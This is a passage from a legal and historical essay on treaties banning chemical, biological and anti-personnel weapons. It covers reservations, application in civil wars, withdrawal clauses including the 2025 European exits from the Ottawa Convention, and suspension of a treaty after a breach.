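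Most of the surviving reservations have little practical effect. Of the 23 states on NTI's list, only Israel and North Korea are outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. The other 21 have promised in that treaty never to use chemical weapons, and a reservation to the Protocol changes only a state's duties under the Protocol. A reservation could matter again if one of these states left the Convention. Even then, according to the ICRC's legal factsheet *1993 Chemical Weapons Convention*, customary law forbids every state to use chemical weapons, whether or not it has joined the Convention.

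### Giving up the last chemical stocks

The ban on chemical weapons took twenty years longer, partly because large armies still had them and planned for their use. In the negotiations of the 1980s, several governments wanted to keep some gas until they were sure others had none. France proposed letting states hold limited "security stocks" while arsenals were being destroyed. It feared that a country with a small arsenal would otherwise be defenceless against gas long before the superpowers had finished destroying theirs.

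The United States also planned for countries that might refuse to join. In September 1989 President George H.W. Bush told the UN that the United States would destroy 98 percent of its chemical weapons within eight years of a treaty, provided the Soviet Union joined too. It would destroy the last two percent only when every state able to build chemical weapons had joined. The Soviet Union's chief arms control negotiator replied the next day that Moscow would eliminate any amount the two sides agreed on, "even 100%", according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). In June 1990 the two governments agreed to stop production and cut their arsenals by 80 percent, with inspectors from both countries watching the destruction (HISTORY.com Editors, 2010, *George H.W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agree to end production*).

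The plan for the last two percent would have carried the Geneva Protocol's right to retaliate into the new treaty. The United States wanted to keep a residual stockpile and the right to use it in retaliation, and each depended on the other. A single country that refused to join could have delayed complete disarmament indefinitely. Other governments could have asked why they should give up all their gas while the United States kept some for emergencies, much as delegates in 1925 had objected to an export ban that favoured the producers.

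Bush reversed both positions on 13 May 1991, shortly after the Gulf War. In a statement published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1991), he gave up the use of chemical weapons "for any reason, including retaliation, against any state", and committed the United States unconditionally to destroying all its stocks within ten years of the treaty's entry into force. Because "any state" included states outside the treaty, the United States was dropping the first of the old reservations as well as the second. The renunciation was to take effect only when the treaty did, so the United States formally kept its right to retaliate until April 1997.

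Bush proposed that parties to the treaty refuse to trade in weapons-related chemicals with states that did not join, and he promised sanctions against violators. Critics thought these measures were inadequate. In *Four Principles for Curtailing The Proliferation of Biological and Chemical Arms*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, urged him to withdraw the declaration and keep a small stockpile, warning that the United States would otherwise be exposed to chemical attack by countries that had not signed.

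The Heritage Foundation was right that a treaty cannot disarm a state that refuses to join it, but it also assumed in its proposal that only chemical weapons can deter a chemical attack. A country with a powerful air force has other ways to punish such an attack, and the Convention does not forbid a state to defend itself with lawful weapons. The objection would be stronger coming from a small country with a weak army and a hostile neighbour outside the treaty, because such a country gives up a lot by promising "never under any circumstances".

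Negotiators completed the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention on 7 August 1992, fifteen months after the American reversal. Fitzwater (1992) announced in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the United States would sign as soon as it could.

### Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, word by word

The first paragraph of Article I begins with "Each State Party", so each state makes the promise individually. The paragraph omits the Protocol's phrase "as between themselves" and does not mention which treaties an enemy has joined or how it has acted. The verb "undertakes" creates a legal duty, and the absolute wording that follows it applies to every act on the list.

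The list starts with much the same verbs as the biological ban, and "retain" rules out the residual stockpile that the United States had wanted. A party also may not transfer the weapons "directly or indirectly" to "anyone", so it cannot pass them through a middleman or store its arsenal with a friendly state outside the treaty.

The next item is a promise not to use chemical weapons, which avoids the gap in the biological treaty. The Protocol had banned "use in war", and the Convention drops the words "in war". The promise does not distinguish between striking first and striking back, and *Sources Of The Law Of War*, a US Army training text, tells soldiers that the Convention forbids use "even in retaliation". A separate paragraph forbids the use of riot control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare, but it does not include the words "under any circumstances".

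The Convention also forbids "any military preparations" to use chemical weapons, which covers acts that may not involve a chemical weapon at all. An army that trained its gunners to fire nerve-agent shells, or drew up target lists for a gas attack, would breach this ban even if it never received the shells. Gas masks, antidotes and protective training remain lawful because they prepare soldiers to survive an attack. Under the 1925 rules, a government could explain its gas drills as preparation for lawful retaliation. It no longer can, because retaliating with chemical weapons is now unlawful.

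Finally, a party may not "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the Convention forbids. This changes the position of allies most clearly. In the 1925 example, Z's gas attack freed X to use gas against Z's ally Y. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, X remains bound towards both enemies whatever Z does, and Y may not help Z. If Y lends Z an airfield for the gas attack, Y breaches the Convention, even if Z never joined it.

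The Biological Weapons Convention has comparable rules on transfer and assistance, but they are in Article III, where the phrase "never in any circumstances" does not apply. The 1996 conference read the ban on transfer as covering any recipient, including subnational groups. The Chemical Weapons Convention puts both rules directly under its absolute wording, so they clearly continue in war.

### Rules on reservations

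The history of the Geneva Protocol shows how much a state can change its commitment by adding a one-sentence reservation when it joins. The later treaties deal with this risk in different ways.

| Treaty | Main promise | Rule on reservations | Retaliation reservation on joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol | "bound as between themselves" | None in the text | Many states made one |
| Biological Weapons Convention | "never in any circumstances" | None in the text, so the general rule applies | Open to challenge as incompatible with the treaty |
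| Chemical Weapons Convention | "never under any circumstances" | Article XXII bars reservations to the articles; reservations to the technical annexes must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose | Barred |
| Ottawa Convention | "never under any circumstances" | Article 19 bars reservations to every article | Barred |

Under Article 19 of the Vienna Convention, if a treaty says nothing about reservations, a state may make one unless it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Gaudreau describes a proposed article for a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that would have allowed reservations except to certain fundamental provisions. Each reservation would have lapsed after five years unless the state renewed it. The conference dropped the article and left the matter to the Vienna Convention. A five-year limit would at least have made governments review reservations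 that some of them kept for decades.

A ban on reservations preserves a treaty's existing obligations but does not add to them. If the 1925 conference had banned reservations, France could not have claimed a right to use gas against a state because of the conduct of that state's ally. On Zanders's reading, however, the Protocol itself was reciprocal, so France would still have been bound only towards other parties and free to retaliate with gas against a gas attack.

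The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, has absolute wording but does not bar reservations, so a government could try to join it while reserving the right to retaliate in kind. Other parties would have a strong case that the reservation was incompatible with the treaty, because an exception for retaliation contradicts "never in any circumstances" and the 1996 conference said as much. But without an express bar they would have to argue that case, each government would decide for itself whether to object, and there might be no court with the power to settle the dispute.

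Absolute wording also helps to enforce a bar on reservations. The Lieber Institute's *Reservations in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Validity* (2025) quotes the legal definition of a reservation, which covers a statement "however phrased or named", so a government cannot escape the bar by calling its reservation a "declaration". It can still claim to be only explaining how it understands the treaty. A statement that the treaty permits retaliation might pass as an honest interpretation if the text said merely that parties "shall not use" a weapon, but it plainly changes a promise never to use the weapon "under any circumstances", so the bar applies.

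A government that joined without a reservation may still claim, during a later war, that the treaty contains an unwritten exception for retaliating in kind. The words "never under any circumstances" rule out such an exception. A bar on reservations does not, because a government that claims an unwritten exception is not making a reservation.

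## Whether the bans cover civil wars and armed groups

A government that cannot claim an exception for retaliation may instead argue that the treaty governs only wars between states, and so does not apply when it is putting down a rebellion. The rebels may argue that they are not bound because they never signed the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's own terms, a state party may not gas a rebel base, but it is much harder to find a rule that prohibits the rebels from gassing an army barracks.

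### A government fighting its own rebels

*The application of the Geneva Conventions by the International Criminal Tribunal* observes that states have been more willing to accept restrictions on how they fight each other than on how they fight internal conflicts. The phrases "in war" and "as between themselves" in the Geneva Protocol reflect this preference. Lorenzat, in *The Current State of Customary International Law*, treats the Protocol as a rule for international conflicts only.

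In August 2013, during Syria's civil war, a large-scale chemical weapons attack hit the Ghouta area of Damascus. Syria was a party to the Protocol and the Geneva Conventions, but Lorenzat finds that neither covered the attack. Common Article 3 of the Conventions applies in civil wars but does not mention weapons. Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The biological, chemical and landmine bans still bind a member state during a civil war, because none limits its main promise to war or to one kind of war. A government that has complied will have no nerve gas or mines when a rebellion starts. An exception for civil war would have to let it stockpile them beforehand or acquire them during the fighting, and the treaties prohibit both.

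The treaties' purposes support the same reading. The preamble in PacLII's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) states the aim "to exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons". The Ottawa Convention was largely a response to mines laid in civil wars in countries such as Cambodia, Angola and Mozambique, and would have made little sense if it had excluded such wars.

According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL, 2025), the Ottawa negotiators also discussed a temporary exception, on national security grounds, for conflicts with an armed group or a non-party state, and an overwhelming majority rejected it. The campaign gave this account while arguing against Ukraine's suspension, so it has an interest in the history, but the treaty itself contains no such exception. Colombia complied by destroying its stockpile in 2004 while it was still fighting the FARC,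 which went on laying mines.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, restricts weapons such as incendiaries and booby traps. It originally applied only to wars between states and certain wars of national liberation, because its first article tied it to the Geneva Conventions' definition of interstate war. Its parties extended the rules on mines to civil wars in 1996 and amended the main treaty in 2001 to extend the others, though the amendment binds only states that accept it. The three bans contain no such limit, so they don't need express words to cover civil wars, though a government might cite the Convention's amendments to argue that they do.

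The 2001 amendment goes further than the bans in one way, by binding "each party to the conflict" in a civil war, including rebels.

### The Tadić decision on chemical weapons

If a government has not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, only customary law can forbid it to use gas in a civil war. The best-known ruling on this came in October 1995 from the Appeals Chamber of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The accused, Duško Tadić, argued that the tribunal could not try violations of the laws of war committed in internal conflicts. The judges therefore had to decide which rules apply in such conflicts. They used chemical weapons as an example, although nobody had accused Tadić of using them.

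The judges began with a principle the UN General Assembly had affirmed in 1968, that parties to a conflict do not have an unlimited choice of means of injuring the enemy. They called it "preposterous" that a state could be allowed to use against its own rebels a weapon it may not use against another state. This is a moral argument, and the judges then looked for evidence that governments accepted it as law.

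After reports that Iraq had gassed its Kurdish population in 1988, the twelve members of the European Community condemned any use of chemical weapons. Britain called the attack on the town of Halabja a grave violation of the Geneva Protocol and humanitarian law. The West German parliament rejected the view that a state may use gas on its own territory because the Protocol does not expressly forbid it. The US State Department acknowledged doubts about whether the Protocol's words "in war" covered internal conflicts, but said that using gas against civilians in such conflicts would break customary law.

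Iraq denied the American accusation that it had used chemical weapons, and its foreign minister confirmed to the United States that Iraq renounced their use inside the country as well as against foreign enemies. Turkey, Egypt and several other states also rejected the accusation, but they disputed only the facts, not whether the law prohibited such use. The ICTY judges concluded that a general consensus had emerged against using chemical weapons in internal conflicts.

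That is a strong conclusion to draw from statements about a single case, most of them by Western governments. The American statement referred only to attacks on civilians, so it did not settle whether a government may gas rebel fighters. Lorenzat points out that abstention is also weak evidence, since a state may simply lack a weapon or see no advantage in using it. She also reports criticism that the Red Cross study of customary law, whose Rule 74 bans chemical weapons in every conflict, developed the law instead of recording it. ICRC's *Rule 70. Weapons of a Nature to Cause Superfluous Injury* asserts that parties to civil wars abstain from weapons banned in wars between states, which is hard to reconcile with the use of chemical weapons in Syria.

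Iraq's response is probably the best evidence for the tribunal's view, because the government had every reason to claim a right to gas rebels but instead denied having done so. Very few states remain outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the customary rule now matters mainly for them and for armed groups.

The tribunal also held that only the "general essence" of the rules for interstate war, not their detailed regulation, extends to civil war. On that view, a customary ban on using gas would not include the Convention's duties to declare stocks and admit inspectors.

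### Tear gas in a civil war

One rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention does depend on what kind of operation a government is conducting. It concerns riot control agents, which are chemicals, such as tear gas, that quickly irritate or disable people and wear off soon after exposure ends. Article I forbids using them "as a method of warfare", while Article II lists law enforcement, "including domestic riot control", among the permitted purposes. A government may therefore use tear gas against a violent crowd but not against soldiers in an enemy trench.

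Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, complained in 2003 that the law allowed American troops to shoot people but not to use a non-lethal gas on them. *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* (2017) defends allowing such gas in policing but not in war, mainly on the basis of dose. For CS, a common tear gas, the dose that would kill half the people exposed is at least 2,500 times the dose that would disable half of them, so police using it outdoors have a wide margin of safety. But American soldiers in Vietnam pumped CS into tunnels and bunkers whose size they rarely knew. By one calculation, a single grenade in a ten-cubic-metre shelter reached the lethal dose in under two minutes.

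The article adds that using tear gas on a battlefield can lead to the use of more toxic chemicals, because soldiers under fire can't easily tell which gas is coming towards them and may retaliate with something worse.

In a war between states, the line between law enforcement and warfare is usually clear, because enemy soldiers are not criminal suspects. Rebels are fighters under the law of war but also criminals under national law, so a government can describe almost any operation against them as policing. Police who use tear gas to arrest three rebel gunmen in an apartment block are probably enforcing the law, but infantry who use it to drive the same gunmen into machine-gun fire are using it as a method of warfare. Many operations fall between these two cases, and the Chemical Weapons Convention defines neither "law enforcement" nor "method of warfare".

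The army's equipment may be better evidence of an operation's purpose than the army's description of it. Chemicals for law enforcement must be of types and in quantities that suit that purpose. *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* cites two commentators on the Convention, Walter Krutzsch and Ralf Trapp, who conclude that states may not fill artillery shells or bombs with riot control agents. Each party must also declare which of these agents it holds, but not how much, so the declaration would not reveal a stock large enough for a battlefield.

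### What binds the rebels

The three bans apply to "each State Party", and an armed group cannot become one. The treaties therefore rely on governments to restrain such groups. Each party to the Chemical Weapons Convention must prohibit people on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids states to do, and must make it a crime. The Ottawa Convention also requires criminal penalties, and the Biological Weapons Convention requires "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the banned activities.

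For example, India's national authority for the chemical treaty (NACWC) published a schedule, *Provisions of the Convention which shall have the force of law*, that reproduces Article I as part of Indian law. The copied text still begins "Each State Party", so a legislature must also state what individuals may not do and set a punishment.

These duties apply only to states that have joined the treaties. In 2004, amid growing concern about terrorism, the UN Security Council extended similar duties to every state in resolution 1540. States must not help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must adopt and enforce laws against such activity. The resolution does not cover landmines. It also relies on governments to enforce these laws, which may do little to deter rebels who already risk prison or death.

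International criminal law applies to individuals directly. The ICTY held in Tadić that both government and rebel fighters can be criminally responsible for breaking certain basic rules on weapons in a civil war. The Rome Statute of 1998, which created the International Criminal Court, at first made using poison gas a war crime only in international conflicts. Its parties adopted an amendment in 2010 to cover civil wars and another in 2017 to add biological weapons in both kinds of war, but these amendments bind only the members that have ratified them. The Statute does not specifically make using anti-personnel mines a crime. Its weapons crimes also cover only use, so a rebel who makes poison gas that is never used has not committed one of them.

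### ISIL's mustard gas

ISIL, the jihadist group also known as Islamic State, seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014. Both states had already joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and resolution 1540 also bound them. ISIL still used sulphur mustard, which blisters the skin and damages the eyes and lungs.

Investigators have attributed several chemical attacks to ISIL. A joint body of the UN and the OPCW concluded in 2016 that ISIL had used sulphur mustard in the Syrian town of Marea on 21 August 2015. In 2017 it reached the same conclusion about an attack on Umm Hawsh in September 2016. An OPCW team reported in February 2024 that it had reasonable grounds to believe that ISIL had also fired mustard at Marea on 1 September 2015. In Iraq, a separate UN team gathered evidence that the group had made its own chemical weapons.

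Neither Iraq nor Syria could send police into a workshop in territory that ISIL held, whatever their laws provided. Neither country belonged to the International Criminal Court, so the court could try ISIL's members only if they were nationals of a member state or if the Security Council referred the matter. ISIL lost its workshops when its enemies retook the territory.

### Landmines and deeds of commitment

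Armed groups use mines far more often than gas because they can improvise mines cheaply. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) lists 13 countries where armed groups used mines in 2024 and 2025. Ten are parties to the Ottawa Convention: Benin, Burkina Faso, Cameroon, the Central African Republic, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Mali, Niger, Nigeria and Togo. The other three, India, Myanmar and Pakistan, are not parties. Human Rights Watch put the previous year's count at five countries or more, though a change in counting may explain part of the increase.

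Human Rights Watch (2026) reports further mine use by armed groups in Colombia, India, Myanmar, Pakistan, Sudan and parts of western and central Africa. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people worldwide in 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that 1,891 of these casualties were in Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents lay mines widely. These totals do not show who laid the mines, and some of the mines date from earlier wars.

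Mali does not breach the Mine Ban Treaty merely because rebels lay mines there. The treaty requires it to take appropriate measures against mine-laying by people or on territory under its jurisdiction or control. The treaty has been much more effective at disarming governments than rebels, and 157 of its 162 parties report that they have no stockpiles. Rebels therefore have fewer mines to steal, but they can still make their own.

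Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, has approached armed groups directly since 2000. A group that signs its *deed of commitment* on mines promises not to use, make, acquire, keep or transfer them "under any circumstances", and to let outsiders monitor its conduct. The deed covers improvised mines if a victim can set them off. More than 50 groups have signed. The main rebel movement in southern Sudan signed in 2001, two years before the Sudanese government ratified the Ottawa Convention.

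Rebels made promises of this kind before Geneva Call existed. The ICTY cites the case of El Salvador's FMLN guerrillas, who undertook in 1988 to follow humanitarian rules that the government was not ready to apply. A group may make such a promise because it wants foreign support or hopes to govern one day. Some governments object that signing a deed gives rebels legitimacy. But a deed is not a treaty, and a group that breaks it risks mainly its reputation. ISIL publicised its own atrocities, so it had little such reputation to lose.

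Armed groups sign deeds of commitment voluntarily, and war crimes law mostly punishes the use of weapons. A treaty's ban on making something therefore binds a private workshop or AI developer only through national law. War weakens enforcement of that law even where the government still controls its territory, because the police and inspectors may be needed at the front and the government may want what the workshop makes.

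## Leaving a weapons treaty during a war

A government may accept that a ban covers the war it is fighting and still try to leave the treaty. Absolute wording does not prevent this, because "never under any circumstances" binds a state only while it is a party. Whether a state can leave during a war depends on the treaty's withdrawal clause, and these clauses differ greatly even between treaties with almost the same main promise.

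### The withdrawal clauses

The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions both let a party withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject matter have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), and the Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1972).

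The withdrawing state decides for itself whether extraordinary events justify leaving. An enemy gas attack would plainly be an extraordinary event related to chemical weapons. An invasion with tanks alone is a weaker case, but neither clause lets anyone reject the state's reasons. The state must send those reasons to the other parties and the UN Security Council, which can put pressure on it during the notice period. Neither clause mentions armed conflict, so a state at war can leave as quickly as one at peace.

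A state can leave the Ottawa Convention without claiming that its supreme interests are in danger, which makes leaving easier in peacetime. Leaving during a war is much harder, because the treaty's wartime clause keeps the state bound until the conflict ends. Practice Source's *Ukraine Symposium* groups this rule, called *postponed withdrawal*, with similar articles in the Geneva Conventions and their 1977 protocols.

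Two later treaties also postpone withdrawal: the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives, and the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Both use "never under any circumstances" in their main promise, so all five weapons treaties in the table have absolute wording. The Geneva Conventions call withdrawal "denunciation".

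| Treaty | Ground for leaving | Notice | Effect of armed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article XIII | Extraordinary events that jeopardise supreme interests | Three months | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XVI | Extraordinary events that jeopardise supreme interests | 90 days | None |
| Ottawa Convention, Article 20 | Any, with a full explanation | Six months | If the state is in a conflict when the notice expires, it stays bound until the conflict ends |
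| Convention on Cluster Munitions, Article 20 | Any, with a full explanation | Six months | Same as the Ottawa Convention |
| Nuclear ban treaty, Article 17 | Extraordinary events that jeopardise supreme interests | Twelve months | If the state is in a conflict when the notice expires, it stays bound until it is no longer in one |
| Geneva Conventions, common article on denunciation | Any | One year | Notice given during a conflict has no effect until peace is concluded and protected people have been released and sent home |

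### A three-year war

Suppose a party to all these treaties is attacked on 1 January 2030 and gives notice of withdrawal from each of them the same day, and the war lasts exactly three years. The middle column shows when each treaty stops binding the state, and the last column shows what would have happened if the state had given notice seven months before the attack.

| Treaty | Notice on 1 January 2030 | Notice on 1 June 2029 |
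|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1 April 2030 | 1 September 2029 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1 April 2030 | 30 August 2029 |
| Ottawa Convention | 1 January 2033 | 1 December 2029 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 1 January 2033 | 1 December 2029 |
| Nuclear ban treaty | 1 January 2033 | 1 January 2033 |
| Geneva Conventions | 1 January 2033 at the earliest | 1 June 2030, on a literal reading |

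A state that gives notice of withdrawal on the day of the attack is free of the Chemical Weapons Convention for 33 of the war's 36 months. It could then lawfully make and store nerve gas, although customary law would still forbid using it. Under the Ottawa Convention, the same state could not lawfully make or lay anti-personnel mines until the war ended. Except for the nuclear ban, the treaties on more destructive weapons are therefore easier to leave in wartime.

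Giving notice in June changes the result for mines and cluster munitions, because the state is then free one month before the attack. Had the enemy invaded in late November, the notice period would have ended during the war, and the state would have stayed bound until the war ended. Because the notice goes to every other party and to the Security Council, an enemy would probably know the date on which the state could start making mines.

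The nuclear ban treaty requires a longer notice period of twelve months. Notice given on 1 June 2029 would therefore expire during the war, and the state would remain bound despite its early notice. The Geneva Conventions also require a year's notice, but their wartime rule depends on when the state gave notice. Read literally, this rule lets a denunciation made in peacetime take effect five months into the war. The first 1977 protocol avoids this gap because its wartime rule depends on when the notice expires. The gap has limited practical importance because many of the Geneva rules also bind states as customary law.

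A war may not have a clear end. The Ottawa Convention refers to "the end of the armed conflict" without defining it, so a state that had stopped fighting under a shaky ceasefire might disagree with the other parties about whether its withdrawal had taken effect. The clause also covers any armed conflict, including a civil war, so a government fighting a long insurgency could give notice of withdrawal and remain bound for decades, even if it wanted to leave because of a threat from a neighbour.

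### Why a threatened state leaves early

If a treaty postpones withdrawal until the end of a war, a state that fears an attack has a reason to leave while it is still at peace. A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has less reason to hurry, since it could be out three months after an invasion. A clause that keeps members in during a war may therefore lead some to leave beforehand, including some that fear a war that never happens.

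The rule also favours the side that chooses when the war starts. An aggressor can give notice, wait six months and then invade, while a victim taken by surprise remains bound by the treaty. Other governments could not stop the aggressor from withdrawing, but they would get some warning of its plans if it gave notice while massing troops on a border.

A state leaving a treaty also needs time to pass its own legislation. According to Estonia (2025), the defence ministers of the Baltic states and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention on 18 March 2025, and Estonia's parliament passed the necessary act on 4 June. Estonia gave notice on 27 June, and its withdrawal took effect on 27 December, more than nine months after the recommendation. An attack on Estonia at any point in those months would have kept the country in the treaty.

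Manufacturing mines adds to the delay, because a party that has complied with the ban has none and may not begin producing them until its withdrawal takes effect. Leaving the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, but a state would likewise have to build an arsenal from nothing while under attack, so leaving is less useful in wartime than the short notice period suggests. A state leaving a limit on AI training would avoid most of this delay, since its data centres would already exist.

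Defense News reported that Ukraine's president signed a decree on 29 June 2025 to begin withdrawing from the Ottawa Convention. It was too late to leave because Ukraine was already at war. Ukraine then tried to suspend the convention instead.

### Five states leave the Ottawa Convention

No state had withdrawn from the Ottawa Convention before 2025. Five then did so within eight months, all of them NATO members that border Russia. Latvia, Lithuania and Poland also border Russia's ally Belarus.

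| State | Notice | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all cite Russia's war against Ukraine in their explanations for leaving (United Nations, *Estonia*, 2025; *Latvia*, 2025; *Lithuania*, 2025; *Poland*, 2025). Finland does not name Russia, but says it wants to be ready for "long-lasting and large-scale warfare" (United Nations, *Finland*, 2025).

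Lithuania gave the fullest military case for leaving. It expects mines to slow an invading army, strengthen lines of physical barriers, and tire and demoralise enemy soldiers. It also argued that membership of the treaty had not protected Ukraine, since Russia laid mines there anyway. Latvia, which had destroyed its last stocks in 2010, said that no alternative could replace what mines add to other weapons. Poland complained that an enemy could exploit the imbalance created by "our legal and moral restraint". This is an argument from reciprocity, which a state can give as a reason for leaving the treaty but not as an excuse for breaking it while still a party.

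None of the five countries cited the wartime rule in Article 20 as a reason for acting when it did. We can only infer that they left early to avoid being held in the treaty, though Finland's wish to prepare for a long war fits that explanation well.

All five states promised to follow the law of armed conflict. Lithuania committed to fencing, marking and recording its minefields, and to starting to clear them soon after active fighting ends. It also remains a party to the 1996 protocol on mines, which restricts the use of mines but does not ban them.

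Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It gave notice on 6 September 2024, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. In the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024), the Lithuanian government recalled that it had signed in 2008 hoping that the rest of the region would follow, but Russia had stayed out and used cluster munitions widely in Ukraine. The government added that newer designs with self-destruct features leave fewer unexploded bomblets behind. That argument would have applied even without a Russian threat.

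### Plans for new mines

Poland has the largest plans. It intends to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from domestic manufacturers, starting in 2026, and officials have raised the possibility of exporting some to allies, according to Landmine Monitor findings reported by The National (2026). Finland plans to begin producing one million mines in 2028, two years after its exit. Lithuania's defence ministry had said it would open formal talks on buying or making mines once the withdrawal took effect, according to LRT's *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025). Human Rights Watch also lists Latvia, but not Estonia, among the states that intend to develop or acquire mines.

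Poland would lay mines only under a "realistic threat of Russian aggression", its deputy defence minister said, as Arab News' *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines* (2026) reports. The prime minister said that Poland would soon be able to mine its eastern borders within 48 hours. Keeping the mines in storage in peacetime protects farmers and hikers for now, but minefields laid in two days would be hard to fence and map properly.

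### Replies from other states and campaigners

The other parties could object to the withdrawals but could not legally block them. Ichikawa (2025), in *Statement by the 22MSP President*, expressed "deep regret" on the parties' behalf the day after the three Baltic notices. According to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025), the parties met in December and "noted with regret" that the five states had decided to leave, called this a setback, and acknowledged that the states were exercising their sovereignty under Article 20. The parties also rejected Ukraine's suspension, saying the treaty does not allow it.

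Some governments wanted stronger language. New Zealand, also speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said the report did not reflect how seriously the withdrawals would affect the treaty's aims (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). Other delegations accepted that the departing states had real security concerns. Lithuania (2025) told the meeting that humanitarian aspirations "cannot substitute for credible defence and deterrence".

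Campaigners differed mainly in tone. An editor of Landmine Monitor told UN News (2025) that steps by several parties "concretely threaten" the treaty's health. The mine-clearance charity MAG acknowledged the "legitimate fears" of Russia's neighbours and asked the three Baltic states to keep following the treaty's norms after leaving it.

The Loop's *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?* makes a more principled objection. It argues that the ban is unconditional, so it should not matter how much danger a party faces, and that leaving sets a dangerous precedent. This describes Article 1 correctly, but Article 20 allows a party at peace to leave for any reason, provided it explains that reason. The essay is more persuasive about who is harmed. People living near a minefield are often citizens of the state that laid it, and a government that mines its own border accepts harm to them to deter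 an enemy.

### Lebanon joins during a war

Lebanon, by contrast, acceded to the Ottawa Convention during an armed conflict. Its cabinet approved accession in January 2026, and it deposited the document with the UN on 1 May. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) notes that the government had shown interest since the early 2000s but had cited the security situation as an obstacle. Because five states left and Lebanon joined, membership fell from 166 states to 162.

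Norwegian People's Aid's *Lebanon joins the Mine Ban Treaty amid war and invasion* contrasts Lebanon's accession with the five European withdrawals and expresses hope that those governments will take note. Lebanon's circumstances differ from theirs. Mines and other explosive remnants killed at least 167 people there between 2015 and 2024, and almost 16 square kilometres were still mined at the end of that period. Lebanon also says it has never produced or exported anti-personnel mines. It has more to gain from the treaty's help with clearance than Finland does, and it probably gives up less. Even so, its accession is evidence against the claim that a government under attack cannot accept the ban.

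The treaty binds Lebanon from 1 November 2026, and so does the rule on postponed withdrawal.

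## Suspension for breach, countermeasures and reprisals

A state still bound by a weapons treaty in wartime may find that its enemy has broken it. Suppose P and Q both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and P shells Q's troops with sarin, a nerve agent. If Q now wants its own sarin, its lawyers can argue that P's breach entitles Q to suspend the treaty. They can also concede that the treaty still applies but call Q's new sarin plant a *countermeasure*, an otherwise unlawful, non-forcible act meant to make a wrongdoer comply. Or they can defend a sarin attack on P's army as a *reprisal*, an otherwise unlawful act of force that a state commits in war to make an enemy stop its own violations.

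### Suspending a treaty that another party has broken

Lawyers disagreed in the 1960s about how readily one party's breach should free the other from a treaty. Some thought that an innocent party needed to be able to threaten to leave, because no court could reliably enforce treaties. Others feared that governments would use a trivial or invented breach to escape a treaty they no longer liked. The International Law Commission's 1966 *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* gave this second group some support, observing that in many cases the state had alleged a breach mainly as a pretext. The threshold for release was already high. US President Calvin Coolidge, arbitrating between Chile and Peru, had found Chile's alleged misconduct too minor to release Peru from an agreement to hold a plebiscite in disputed territory.

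Under the Commission's compromise, now Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a material breach does not end or suspend anything by itself. It gives the other side a ground to *invoke* through the usual procedure of notice and objection. In a treaty between two states, the injured one may invoke the breach to suspend or end the treaty. In a treaty with many parties, Article 60 allows three responses:

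- All the other parties, acting unanimously, may suspend or end the treaty, either with the violator alone or among everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any party except the violator may suspend the treaty for itself, if the breach "radically changes the position of every party" as regards further performance.

Suspending the Chemical Weapons Convention towards P alone would not help Q, because if Q built a sarin plant it would still breach its obligations to every other party. The same is true of an oversized training run under a treaty that limits them. By contrast, under a trade treaty, if P raises its tariff on Q's wheat, Q can raise its tariff on P's steel without changing its tariffs on other countries.

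The rule on radical change covers treaties in which each state's restraint depends on everyone else's, and disarmament is the usual example. When one party secretly rearms, all the others are less safe than they were when they promised to disarm. But under this rule, one gas attack by P might entitle every other member of the Convention to start making chemical weapons, including states on other continents with no part in the war.

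Q can also lose its right by waiting. Under what is now Article 45, a state may no longer invoke a breach if it knew the facts and its conduct shows that it accepted the treaty as still in operation. If Q admitted inspectors and attended the members' meetings without complaint for five years after the attack, it would then have trouble invoking the attack.

### The exception for humanitarian provisions

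Article 60(5) makes an exception for provisions "relating to the protection of the human person" in treaties of a humanitarian character, which a state may not suspend in response to a breach. The paragraph's main example is bans on reprisals against protected people. The Vienna Conference added the paragraph by 88 votes to none, with seven abstentions, according to the International Law Commission's commentary in *Countermeasures*.

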